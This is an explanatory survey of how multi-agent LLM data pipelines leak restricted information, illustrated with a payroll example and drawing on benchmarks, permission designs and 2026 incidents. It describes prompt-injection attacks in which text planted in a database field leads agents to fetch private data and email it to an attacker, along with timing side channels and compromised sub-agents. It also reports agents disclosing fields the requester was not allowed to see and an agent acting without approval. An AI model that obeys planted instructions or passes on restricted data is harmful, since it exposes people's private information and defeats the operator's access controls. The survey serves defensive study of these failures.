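# Information leakage through intermediary AI agents

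## The pipeline, its assumptions and its adversaries

Information leakage through intermediary AI agents occurs when AI systems that fetch and pass on data give restricted information to someone who is not authorized to have it. An AI agent, in this setting, is a large language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a database or an email service, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Often, one agent interacts with the user and another queries the data. Commercial products already include agents that query data; *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and BigQuery.

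Agents that work with data let someone who cannot write SQL, the standard language for querying databases, ask about sales or staffing in ordinary words. When chatbots only answered questions, an operator could enforce privacy in one place, by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in data agents, that these agents remove that single checkpoint, because sensitive values pass through queries, retrieved rows, tool calls and stored notes long before the user reads anything.

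### One request, step by step

A department has five employees, who earn 50, 52, 56, 62 and 80 thousand a year. Dana earns the 80 thousand. The user is a budget planner elsewhere in the company, who may learn department averages but no individual's pay. The user asks for the department's average salary. The five salaries total 300 thousand, so the right answer is 60 thousand.

The question goes to the user-facing agent (an orchestrator, if it also hands out work to other agents). That agent sends the data agent a message, such as "find the mean salary in this department", which the user normally never sees. The data agent turns the message into a query. It can either have the database compute the mean and return one number, or fetch five names and salaries and calculate the mean itself. If it fetches the rows, Dana's salary of 80 thousand enters its context, the text the model works from.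 The data agent then returns the result, and the user-facing agent writes "The average is 60 thousand", which is all the user sees. The messages, the query and any rows may well survive in logs that an engineer can open.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test suite for workplace agents, uses a pipeline very close to this one. An employee assistant with access only to a public directory passes a planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist's tool returns a colleague's full record, the specialist replies in free text, and the assistant relays the reply. The requester never asks for private data, but received restricted fields in 70 of 90 runs across ten models.

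What travels back from the data agent is a design decision, and three designs cover most of the possibilities.

| Design | What the user-facing agent receives | What the user sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full result | Five names and salaries | "60 thousand", provided the agent keeps the rest back | Dana's pay is one careless sentence away from the user |
| Reduced result | The number 60 | "60 thousand" | A follow-up question needs a fresh query |
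| Direct to screen | Word that the query ran | 60, in a table or chart | The agent cannot check or explain the figure |

The user-facing agent can handle follow-ups and notice a missing row if it receives the full result. If it receives only the reduced result, it cannot disclose Dana's salary from that result, however the user words the request, because the salary is not in its context. The data agent may still hold all five if it fetched them.

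Sending the result straight to the screen has precedents. OpenAI's developer reference for apps inside ChatGPT separates fields that the model reads verbatim from result metadata that only the on-screen component receives. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar SQL agent that keeps query results away from the model, so that text in the database cannot influence it. The model then can't check whether a result answers the question. This design also doesn't restrict what the user sees. If the query fetched five rows, the screen shows all five, including Dana's. The design is therefore safe only where the user may see the unaltered result.

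### Four meanings of "leak"

When the full-result design works as intended, the user-facing agent receives five salaries and the user reads only "60 thousand". Whether anything has leaked depends on the definition of leakage, and the literature uses at least four.

One definition of a leak is the breach of an access rule. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents permissions as a graph whose nodes are people, tools and data stores. Information may flow between two nodes only if an edge joins them, and a flow without an edge violates "data isolation". The planner is allowed to have averages, so by this definition nothing has leaked. But the paper's procedure traces each piece of information back to its sources, and the average of 60 comes from five salaries that have no edge to the planner. Someone therefore has to give the average an entry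 of its own. Security researchers call this kind of deliberate, rule-governed release declassification.

Under contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, given the sender, the recipient, the person whom the information concerns and the purpose. Giving a planner a department average for planning fits those norms, so it is not a leak under this theory either. Contextual integrity and access rules give different results if the planner asks the agent to paste the 60 into an email to a recruiter at a rival firm. The planner may read the figure, so the request satisfies a rule about who may read it, but sending the figure to the recruiter still violates the norms of the setting.

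Data minimisation leads to the opposite conclusion about the original request, because it requires that each agent receive only what the task needs, and the user-facing agent needed one number. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) turns this legal principle into a test. For each scenario, it lists the sensitive fields, marks those the task requires, and records a leak when any of the others appears in a channel, including messages between agents. A more cautious label for the payroll case is internal exposure, which means that restricted data is in agents' messages, memory or logs but has not reached an unauthorised person.

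The strictest of the four is noninterference. The classical version, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) puts it, asks whether variation in a protected input can affect an observable output. Write *d* for the restricted data, *q* for the user's question and *V*(*q*, *d*) for everything the user can observe. Noninterference requires that

*V*(*q*, *d*) = *V*(*q*, *d*′) for every question *q* and every pair of possible datasets *d* and *d*′.

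If Dana's pay rises from 80 to 85, the average rises from 60 to 61. The change in restricted data changes what the user sees, so noninterference fails. It would fail for any accurate average, which suggests that the definition is too strict. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, raises the same objection using the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its owner's availability. Noninterference rules out this disclosure even though the owner wants it.

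The usual fix is to allow for permitted flows. For the payroll, any two datasets with the same average must then give the user the same view. Salaries of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 thousand average 60 thousand, as the real ones do. The agent passes if it answers "60 thousand" in both cases. If it adds "though one person earns far more than the rest" for the real figures, it fails, as it should, because that remark reveals something about Dana that the average does not. This weaker test comes closest to the purpose of the company's rule.

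Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is anything the real agent reveals that the reference agent does not. The operator therefore does not have to write a release policy for every task. But a plan that displays all five salaries passes, because the reference agent displays them too.

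So the same event is clean by two definitions and a leak by two others, which means that leakage rates from different papers may hardly be comparable. In 3 of the 73 cases in which Ma and colleagues' specialist disclosed restricted fields, the assistant did not pass them on. They score those cases as an intercepted anomaly, with no realised failure, whereas a strict minimisation test would count all 73. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on orchestrators, counts an attack as successful only if the exact data arrives at the attacker's own email address. Private data sent to a wrong address scores as a failed attack. By contrast, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) counts paraphrases, confirmations, denials and even selective edits to a document that give a fact away.

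### Five assumptions

For the planner to end up with the department average and nothing more, five things have to be true at once.

The query has to run with the user's permissions. Since the planner is not allowed to read salary rows, the database must offer something the planner can read, such as a view that returns only means, and the data agent must query it under the planner's identity. Wang and colleagues warn of agents that reach the database through a shared service account with broader privileges than the person asking has. An agent that uses its own greater access for someone who lacks it is a confused deputy; Siu and colleagues give the example of a user without access to the HR database who asks for all employee salaries. Naik and colleagues' test system enforces permissions correctly at this step. Its SQL agent cannot retrieve the private table for an unprivileged user, or even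 discover that it exists, so rewording a direct request does not get the data.

When the data agent reads the rows on its own authority, the pipeline relies more heavily on the assumption that agents withhold what they should. Ma and colleagues gave their specialist a channel for finding out who the requester was and what that person could see, but the specialist did not use it to ask about the requester's scope in any of the 90 runs. The assistant added little protection, stopping only the three disclosures already mentioned. In the 30 human-resources runs, pay never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21, as did the colleague's status on a performance plan or watch list. The rule barred all of these fields alike. Perhaps the models' training makes them more guarded about salaries than about ratings, but the experiment does not test that explanation, and the difference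 is a poor basis for a security policy.

Permitted answers must also not combine to reveal a forbidden one. Suppose Dana moves to another department and the planner asks again. The remaining four people average 55 thousand. The planner can subtract four times 55 thousand from five times 60 thousand to get Dana's salary, 80 thousand, even though the rule allowed both averages. Wang and colleagues point out that conventional access control may miss this kind of cumulative disclosure because each query is legitimate on its own. Lahjouji and Colaco use "inference" for deducing a hidden fact from a single response and "compositional leakage" for disclosure that emerges only from two or more.

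A language model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same context, so it can treat a sentence in a database field as a command. This is called indirect prompt injection. Naik and colleagues placed such a sentence in the department-name field of a public table. When a privileged user later asked a harmless question that touched the field, the SQL agent fetched private data, and the orchestrator had a third agent email it to the attacker. The private query broke no access rules, because it ran for a user who was allowed to make it. Even when queries run with the user's permissions, security therefore still depends on the assumption that agents do not follow instructions in the data. Shim and colleagues set injection aside, partly because OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol has one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. That is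 a large improvement, but a planted sentence can stay in a table, so an attack that fails on one query may succeed on a later one.

The last assumption is that internal messages and logs stay private. Under the full-result design, the message between the two agents contains Dana's salary. El Yagoubi and colleagues found sensitive fields far more often in such messages than in final answers. Whether that matters depends on who can read those messages. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) frames the general question well: under what conditions does an agent's hidden dependence on sensitive content become observable to an attacker?

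An attacker can observe an agent without opening its logs. Dongol separates three levels of observation. At the lowest, an attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it. At the next, it also sees when each step happens, and at the highest, it also sees which requests the system refused. An agent can be secure at one level and leak at another. In one of Dongol's examples, a user named Alice must approve the exact wording of each reply before her agent may send it, and each approval covers one message. An attacker's email induces the agent to try to send a private value early. The monitor blocks the attempt unless the value happens to match the approved reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the message learns nothing from this, but one who also sees its timing learns whether the two match. Refusals can be just as informative.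 If the payroll agent declines to say whether anyone in a department earns more than 75 thousand, but readily answers "no" for departments where nobody does, a refusal reveals that someone does.

### Who is on the other side

Lahjouji and Colaco sort adversaries by intent, position and what they can observe. They give the most weight to what adversaries can observe, because seeing only final answers poses a different problem from seeing intermediate channels. For the payroll pipeline, sorting by position is simplest. The table includes the case with no adversary, which is the case Ma and colleagues tested. It also includes a compromised agent, the chief concern of Muruaga (2026) in *Bounded Agents*. Muruaga assumes that an attacker may fully control one component, even the orchestrator, and examines how much that component's permissions let it do.

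| Adversary | Sees | Controls | Published threat models, and what they exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The answer to an honest question | Only the honest question | El Yagoubi and colleagues include this case; across all their cases they exclude attackers with administrative access to the infrastructure, attacks on model training and exploits of the user interface |
| A prying user | Answers over many turns, refusals, perhaps delays | The wording, number and order of questions | Wang and colleagues exclude changes to model weights, system code, policies or the database software |
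| An outsider who plants text | Often only what the system sends out | Text in a record, email or web page that an agent will read | Naik and colleagues leave open how the text gets in; Dongol excludes multi-agent systems, side channels and tampering with tools |
| A compromised agent | Whatever passes through that agent, and which of its actions succeed | Its messages and tool calls, within its permissions | Muruaga excludes attacks on the permission-checking infrastructure, forged signatures and activity across sessions; the baseline is one compromised component |
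| An outside recipient | Messages and shared documents from the agent | Its own requests, adapted over many turns | Shim and colleagues exclude compromised tools, side channels and prompt injection |

The rows can overlap. Wang and colleagues allow an outside contributor and an internal user to collude, and Naik and colleagues suggest that the person who plants the text could be an entry-level employee with permission to add records. In the payroll company that might be the planner, who could then see the answers like the prying user and plant text in the data like the outsider.

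*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The payroll pipeline belongs to the simplest tier, where one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Once the user-facing agent corresponds with a supplier's agent, part of the exchange is outside the company's control, as is whatever the supplier's agent stores.

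A guarantee applies only within its threat model, so the exclusions deserve as much attention as the adversaries. Dongol's proofs concern an agent that follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted, and they do not automatically extend to two agents exchanging free text. Shim and colleagues' defence must handle a manipulative correspondent, but its reported results do not cover planted instructions. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat exposure in internal channels as a risk partly because infrastructure providers might have access to them, yet their threat model excludes anyone with administrative access to the infrastructure.

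Muruaga's exclusion of activity across sessions is most relevant to Dana's case. The subtraction that yields 80 thousand needs one average from before the move and one from after, and the planner would naturally ask for them weeks apart. The leak requires no compromised component or planted text. Siu and colleagues observe that current benchmarks typically reset an agent's context between tasks, so they miss violations that span sessions. A system could therefore do well on such a benchmark and still reveal Dana's salary to anyone who asks the same permitted question before and after the move.

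## Whose permissions the data agent uses

The planner could work out Dana's salary from two averages, but it could also ask the data agent for it. Whether that request succeeds depends first on whose permissions the data agent uses when it queries the database. The data agent may well be able to read every salary, since it has to produce averages for the planner and perhaps full records for the head of payroll.

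### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing records, because it had permission to write to BILL even though the customer did not.

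Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing the name BILL would not help much, because SYSX holds other sensitive files and more may be added. The code was correct until Tymshare added the permission. Hardy thinks the underlying fault is that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write.

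Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own permissions and the customer's. Some applications soon needed more than two sets of permissions, and the mechanism was hard to extend to things other than files. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and authorize its use. The customer then gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without access to BILL has no capability for it to give, so the attack fails without any check on file names.

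Hardy's customer destroyed data, but the same arrangement can disclose it. Siu and colleagues state the condition for agents using their permission graph. Let *R* be the set of permitted edges, *u* the user, *a* the agent and *t* the resource. The agent is a confused deputy if the user's request leads it to access *t* when

(*u*, *t*) ∉ *R* and (*a*, *t*) ∈ *R*.

Suppose the planner requests Dana's salary from the data agent, which has an edge to the salary table that the planner lacks. If the data agent runs the query, it meets the condition because the condition concerns access, not disclosure. This holds even if the user-facing agent later withholds the figure.

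Read literally, it also applies to the legitimate question if the data agent fetches all five salaries to calculate the average. A view that returns only department averages avoids this, because the data agent can query the view with the planner's own permissions, which don't allow looking up Dana's salary.

### Shared accounts and delegation

The easiest way to connect an agent to a database is a service account, a single login that the agent uses for everyone. The database receives the same identity whether the question came from the planner or the head of payroll, so it applies the same rules to both and its log doesn't distinguish them. The account needs enough access to answer the most privileged user's questions, so only the agent can keep the planner from reading the salary table.

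Under delegation, the agent instead presents a credential that ties the query to a particular user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares the credentials available for this. A static key shows only that the caller has the key. A sign-in assertion establishes who the user is but does not authorize any action. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, issues tokens that carry delegated permission. An extension called token exchange lets an agent trade such a token for a new one that records the chain of delegation.

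The permission in an OAuth token is usually coarse. A scope such as "files.read" allows the holder to read files, but it does not specify the task, the relevant documents or who may receive the contents. For the payroll, a token that identifies the planner is enough if the database already has rules about what planners may read, but not if the database relies on the token to show that this planner wants one department's average for a budget.

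Delegation takes more work than a service account. Every user needs an identity that the database recognises, and someone has to write a view for each kind of permitted answer. Delegation can also give the agent too much access. If the head of payroll asks how many people work in the department, a token with all of that person's permissions allows the agent to read every salary, although the agent needs no salary data to answer.

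### How scope gets lost, and how to narrow it

The planner's identity can be lost when one agent passes a request to another. The user-facing agent's message, "find the mean salary in this department", does not identify the planner. If the data agent then logs in under its own name, the database correctly identifies the data agent as the caller but cannot apply the planner's limits. Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure in an accounts department. A user gives an orchestrator read-only permission to summarise invoices, the orchestrator passes work to a finance agent without that limit, and the finance agent makes a payment with a valid credential.

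*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats instructions from one agent to a more privileged one as a form of the confused deputy problem. It proposes mandatory access control, in which an administrator assigns fixed labels to agents, tools and databases and writes rules for which paths between them are allowed. A monitor outside the agents enforces the rules.

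Common software for building agents leaves this kind of control to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran a test in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. None of the three agent frameworks confined an agent's authority by default. The protocol ties each token to one server but has no way to narrow permissions as one agent delegates to another.

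A separate audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorizing a particular call to it. An agent that is given a salary-lookup tool for one employee can call it with any employee's name. LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Checking the format of those values doesn't stop the agent from looking up the wrong person's salary, because any employee's name has the right format.

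Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, compares those values with lists that the operator wrote in advance and the model cannot change. It denied all 48 prepared bypass attempts, as well as 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier denials. A check outside the model can still have ordinary bugs. An earlier prototype of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passes a careless comparison with a spending limit.

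To keep authority from spreading, each agent can pass on less authority than it received. Dantuluri and Sundi draw on macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. The planner's token might at first allow everything the planner may do. The user-facing agent restricts it to department averages, and a further restriction limits it to one department for the next five minutes. If the data agent then requests Dana's row, a program outside the model rejects the request, whatever led the model to make it.

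Dantuluri and Sundi tested a similar scheme in 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared credential and an average of 1.5 with a narrowed token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is a minor concern. The result should be read with caution, partly because Dantuluri and Sundi's company sells a related product, but mainly because it follows almost directly from the set-up, in which the shared credential allowed every action and the narrowed token allowed only the delegated sub-task. Someone still has to turn an English request into the right list of permissions, and Surapani and colleagues regard that step as unsettled.

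### Where to enforce the rule

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a permission check. A check close to the model can take the task into account, but an agent may find a way around it. A check close to the data is much harder to avoid, but it often receives only a credential and a query.

The database itself can restrict access by table, column or row, and it applies the restriction to every query under a given identity, however the model came to write it. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) points out that when a query requests restricted data, some databases return an error while others silently suppress part of the result. In its example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest sales per employee, and the model writes a query that uses an employee table closed to analysts. The database blocks the query,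 so nothing leaks, but the analyst gets neither an answer nor a proper refusal.

Silent suppression can produce a wrong answer that looks right. If a row rule hides Dana's record from the planner, the agent may average the other four salaries and report 55 thousand as the whole department's average.

Documents need an equivalent rule. An agent that answers from documents usually searches an index and copies the matching passages into its context. A permission filter should check each document's access list and drop the passages the user may not open before any text reaches the model. A filter applied to the finished answer would have to recognise Dana's salary even in a paraphrase. The index must also reflect changes to the original permissions promptly. If human resources restricts a folder on Monday and the index updates on Friday, the agent can quote from the folder until then to people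 who have lost access.

Access control can also stop a model from writing a forbidden query. A language model writes SQL one token, or word fragment, at a time, scoring the candidates for each token and choosing among them. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) presents a system that tracks the position in the query. Whenever a column name comes next, the system sets the scores of all disallowed columns to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose them. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses.

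Their policy distinguishes between the ways a query can use a column. A salary column can be marked "aggregate only", so a query can average the salaries but not list them. This is very close to the planner's rule. A policy that could only allow or forbid the whole column would either block the planner's legitimate question or allow the one about Dana.

Miyamoto and colleagues tested models on 1,034 questions from Spider, a standard benchmark for turning ordinary questions into database queries (text-to-SQL). Claude Opus 4.5, with the policy in its prompt, wrote a forbidden query for 20.4% of them. Automatic checking with up to three retries reduced that to 0.5%. With the constraint, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a much smaller open model, wrote no forbidden queries. It produced a permitted, working query for 88.7% of the questions, compared with 68.4% for Opus with retries.

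A query that is permitted and runs may still not return what the user asked for. When the original query was allowed, the larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, returned the right result 48.2% of the time under the constraint. The method also covers only basic SQL and needs access to the model's token scores, which is why the experiment applied it only to open models.

The zero means that no query broke the column policy, but a query that complied could still have revealed a salary. A query for the average salary of employees named Dana uses the salary column only inside an average, so it complies if the policy lets names appear in conditions. It returns 80 thousand, which is one person's salary if only one employee is named Dana.

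### Telling the model to refuse

The remaining option is to tell the model the user's role and ask it to refuse forbidden requests. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* by adding access rules to Spider and to a harder collection, BIRD. Each database had four roles, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few non-sensitive tables. A conventional program determined the right decision for each of about 55,000 combinations of question and role.

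They scored refusals by F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were right) with recall (the share of forbidden requests that were refused). On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.70 out of 1 when it made the decision and wrote the query in one step. The score rose to 0.85 when one call wrote the query and a second call checked it against the policy. With two calls, recall was 0.947 and precision was 0.775, so the system let through about one forbidden request in twenty, and more than a fifth of its refusals were mistaken.

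Training helped mainly on familiar material. A version of Mistral 7B trained on Spider scored 0.93 on new Spider questions but 0.66 on BIRD. Long policies were a problem for every approach, and the two-step check's score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. Real companies' policies are likely to be longer and less tidy than those in the test.

Fei and colleagues ran a similar test with stronger models and 21,502 combinations of question and role, across 53 databases. A language model proposed the roles, and a set of roles entered the benchmark only if at least three of four human reviewers approved it. The model being tested received the role's permissions in its prompt and had to write a permitted query or refuse. A violation is a query that breaks the policy, or any query written when the model should have refused.

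| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark that calls for refusal | 47% | 65% | 76% |
| Violations, GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Violations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Violations, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Violations, Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The Snowflake model, which specialises in writing SQL, hardly ever refused. The figures for the other models understate the problem, because they are percentages of all questions, including those the model should answer. GPT-5's 10.5% on BIRD could amount to one in six of the questions it should have refused.

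On the other hand, many violations would not expose anything. Of the roughly 194 violations GPT-5-mini committed per run on BIRD, about 126 used only permitted columns, as if an agent asked about Dana's pay had answered with Dana's job grade. In about 69, the query named a real column that the role was not allowed to read. A database with the right rules would have stopped these more dangerous queries.

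Hiding the forbidden columns from the model had mixed results. Violations fell for several open models, but for GPT-5-mini they rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5-mini also named real forbidden columns about 144 times per run, roughly twice as often as when it could see them. This may be because a model that sees a column in the database description but not in the user's permissions can infer that the request is forbidden. When the column is hidden, the model may instead guess a likely column name and continue.

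After Llama 3 SQLCoder was trained to refuse, its violation rate on Spider fell from 50.4% to 5.6%, but its wrongful refusals rose from none to 20.4% of all questions.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a planner who can rephrase a question many times needs only one failure. Fei and colleagues want the database to keep enforcing the rules, and see the model's judgement as a way to give users better answers and fewer errors. If the model then fails to refuse a request, the database still rejects the query, whereas an agent using a shared account with access to everything would reveal Dana's private information to the planner.

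### Two incidents in 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and documents, had a different kind of permission failure in early 2026. Companies can label emails as confidential and set policies that keep Copilot from processing them. A code error caused Copilot to summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these policies. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the error was discovered on 21 January and that Microsoft later deployed a configuration update worldwide. The error did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in Sent Items and Drafts, including incoming messages.

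Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The published facts are consistent with that, since the emails were in the users' own folders. A support dashboard for National Health Service (NHS) workers in England also showed a notice about the fault. According to GMX, the NHS told BBC News that the processed emails would remain with their creators and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

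TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's reply true but beside the point, because the policies did not authorize the AI to process the emails. In the notation above, the user had an edge to the email and the agent had none, which is the reverse of a confused deputy. Running Copilot with the user's permissions would not have prevented the fault, because the user was allowed to read the emails. A system with such labels has to limit the agent to what both the user's permissions and its own allow. According to Microsoft, the fault exposed the emails internally but did not leak them to another person.

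In a March 2026 incident at Meta, employees could see sensitive company and user data outside their normal access for about two hours. Meta classified the event as "Sev 1". Accounts of the agent's role differ. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that Meta confirmed an internal agent gave faulty guidance, which led an engineer to expose the data. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also reports that the agent acted "without approval", but its summary does not specify which action needed approval.

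If Knowles's account is right, the exposure came from the steps the engineer took on the agent's advice, rather than from the agent simply repeating a restricted result. The agent could have given that bad advice without reading any of the exposed data, and employees could see the data without asking the agent. The engineer was closer to Hardy's compiler, with the authority to make a change and a bad instruction about how to use that authority. Tighter limits on what the agent could read might have made no difference. A second check on any change that widens access would have been more useful.

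### What correct permissions leave unsolved

Even if the planner's identity reaches the payroll company's database, each agent passes on less authority than it received, and the planner's view returns only averages, the planner can still combine permitted answers to infer private data. Fei and colleagues exclude this kind of inference from their benchmark, giving the example of a role that may not read salaries but can multiply hourly wages by hours worked. An attacker can also plant an instruction and wait for a privileged user, whose agent will then fetch private data with valid permissions.

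Database permissions also control what an agent may read, but they do little to control what it writes afterwards. Suppose the head of payroll, who may see every salary, asks an agent with the same permissions to explain the department's budget in a note to all staff. Every query behind the note is authorized, including the one that returns Dana's salary of 80 thousand. ScopeGate would not help if the agent returned the note as text, because it checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to its user. Unless the head of payroll notices the figure before sending the note, Dana's privacy depends on the model's judgement about what to leave out.

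## Disclosure when nobody is attacking

If the planner's agent receives the full result, it has to judge what to leave out, just as the head of payroll's agent does. Suppose it reports an average of 60 thousand, and the planner asks why the figure is so high for a department of mostly junior staff. The clearest explanation is that one person earns 80 thousand and the other four average 55 thousand. If the agent gives that explanation, the planner can probably guess what Dana earns, despite only wanting to understand a budget line.

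The agent is instructed to be helpful, but sometimes the fact that would help is one it must not disclose. More often, the same source contains both useful and confidential information, as when meeting notes include an agenda and a complaint about a colleague. No rule outside the model separates the two, so the model has to decide what to share based on the recipient, the purpose and whatever it has learned about discretion at work.

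### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios for their AgentLeak benchmark, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario has 29 private fields, and the task needs three of them. Half the scenarios contain no attack. Five models attempted each scenario both as a single agent and as a pair, with a coordinator delegating to a worker. This produced 4,979 usable traces, which record what the agents wrote and stored.

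The benchmark distinguishes seven channels: the final answer, messages between agents, inputs to tools, outputs from tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. If *V* is the set of private fields and *A* the set that the task needs, a channel with content *c* leaks when

sim(*v*, *c*) > 0.72 for at least one field *v* that is in *V* but not in *A*.

Here "sim" is a score for how closely the content matches the field in meaning. The score is needed because 82% of the leaks they detected were paraphrases, such as saying that a balance "exceeds $50,000" instead of giving the exact sum. The rule is strict because a match with any one of about 26 forbidden fields counts as a leak. They measured final answers, messages and memory in every trace, but the other channels only in smaller tests.

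| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages between agents leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% |

Single agents leaked information in 43.2% of final answers, so adding a second agent seems to have reduced leakage to the user. But the coordinator also had more structured instructions, which El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference. Shared memory leaked in 46.7% of the two-agent runs, and at least one of the three measured channels leaked in 68.9%.

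Attacks hardly changed these rates. In scenarios without an attack, 26.6% of final answers and 69.3% of messages leaked information. In a separate test of four agent frameworks, the paper reports a lower rate for messages, between 28% and 35%. It attributes the lower rate to the absence of attacks in that test, but the 69.3% rate was also measured without attacks, which contradicts this explanation.

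According to the abstract, audits of final answers alone also miss 41.7% of violations. That figure is the difference between the 68.9% of runs with any leak and the 27.2% with a leak in the final answer. In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs, a message or the memory leaked but the final answer did not. The audits would therefore miss about three in five of the runs with a leak.

All five models date from 2024, so the exact rates say little about current systems.

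### Whether internal exposure is a leak

The full-result design leaks under El Yagoubi and colleagues' rule, even when the planner reads only the average. The company could reasonably object that nobody unauthorised has read the data. Both agents run under its control, and a message between them is arguably no more a disclosure than copying a row from disk into memory.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) supports that objection. It reports that its automated judge sometimes wrongly treated mere access to sensitive data as a violation, even though no data had leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues partly concede the point. They distinguish between breaking a minimisation policy, raising the risk of a breach, and an actual breach, and say that their benchmark mainly measures the first.

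The argument for counting internal exposure depends on what happens to the message afterwards. It can stay in logs and memory for months. If the engineers who maintain the logs are not allowed to see salaries, Dana's pay reaches an unauthorised person as soon as one of them opens the file. An attacker who takes over one agent also gets whatever the others have sent it. Data protection rules also apply inside organisations. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite the European Union's GDPR and the "minimum necessary" standard in American health privacy law, though they regard the legal status of messages between agents as unsettled.

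Their results also suggest that a system whose agents overshare with each other is more likely to overshare with the user. Messages leaked in 68.8% of runs, and at least one measured channel leaked in 68.9%, so a final answer almost never leaked unless a message had leaked too. However, they recorded only whether each channel leaked, not which field, so the message and the final answer may have leaked different facts.

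Much of the dispute would disappear if researchers recorded who received each message. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) uses the same seven channels but also records whether the recipient was one of the scenario's original agents, presumed to be authorised, or one added by the system's layout. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* separates internal exposure from what an observer can recover. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a message between agents from different organisations crosses a trust boundary, which makes it a disclosure by any definition.

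If the payroll company restricts access to its logs as tightly as access to its salary table, the 68.8% measures how much a later failure could expose. It is not comparable with the 27.2%, which counts private facts that already reached the final answer.

### Tests of ordinary office work

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dispute by counting only what an agent finally sends. In each of its 125 cases, an employee asks an agent to write to a superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone in another part of the organisation or an outsider. The agent searches simulated emails, chats and calendars, and finds four facts that the recipient needs and four on the same subject that the recipient should not get.

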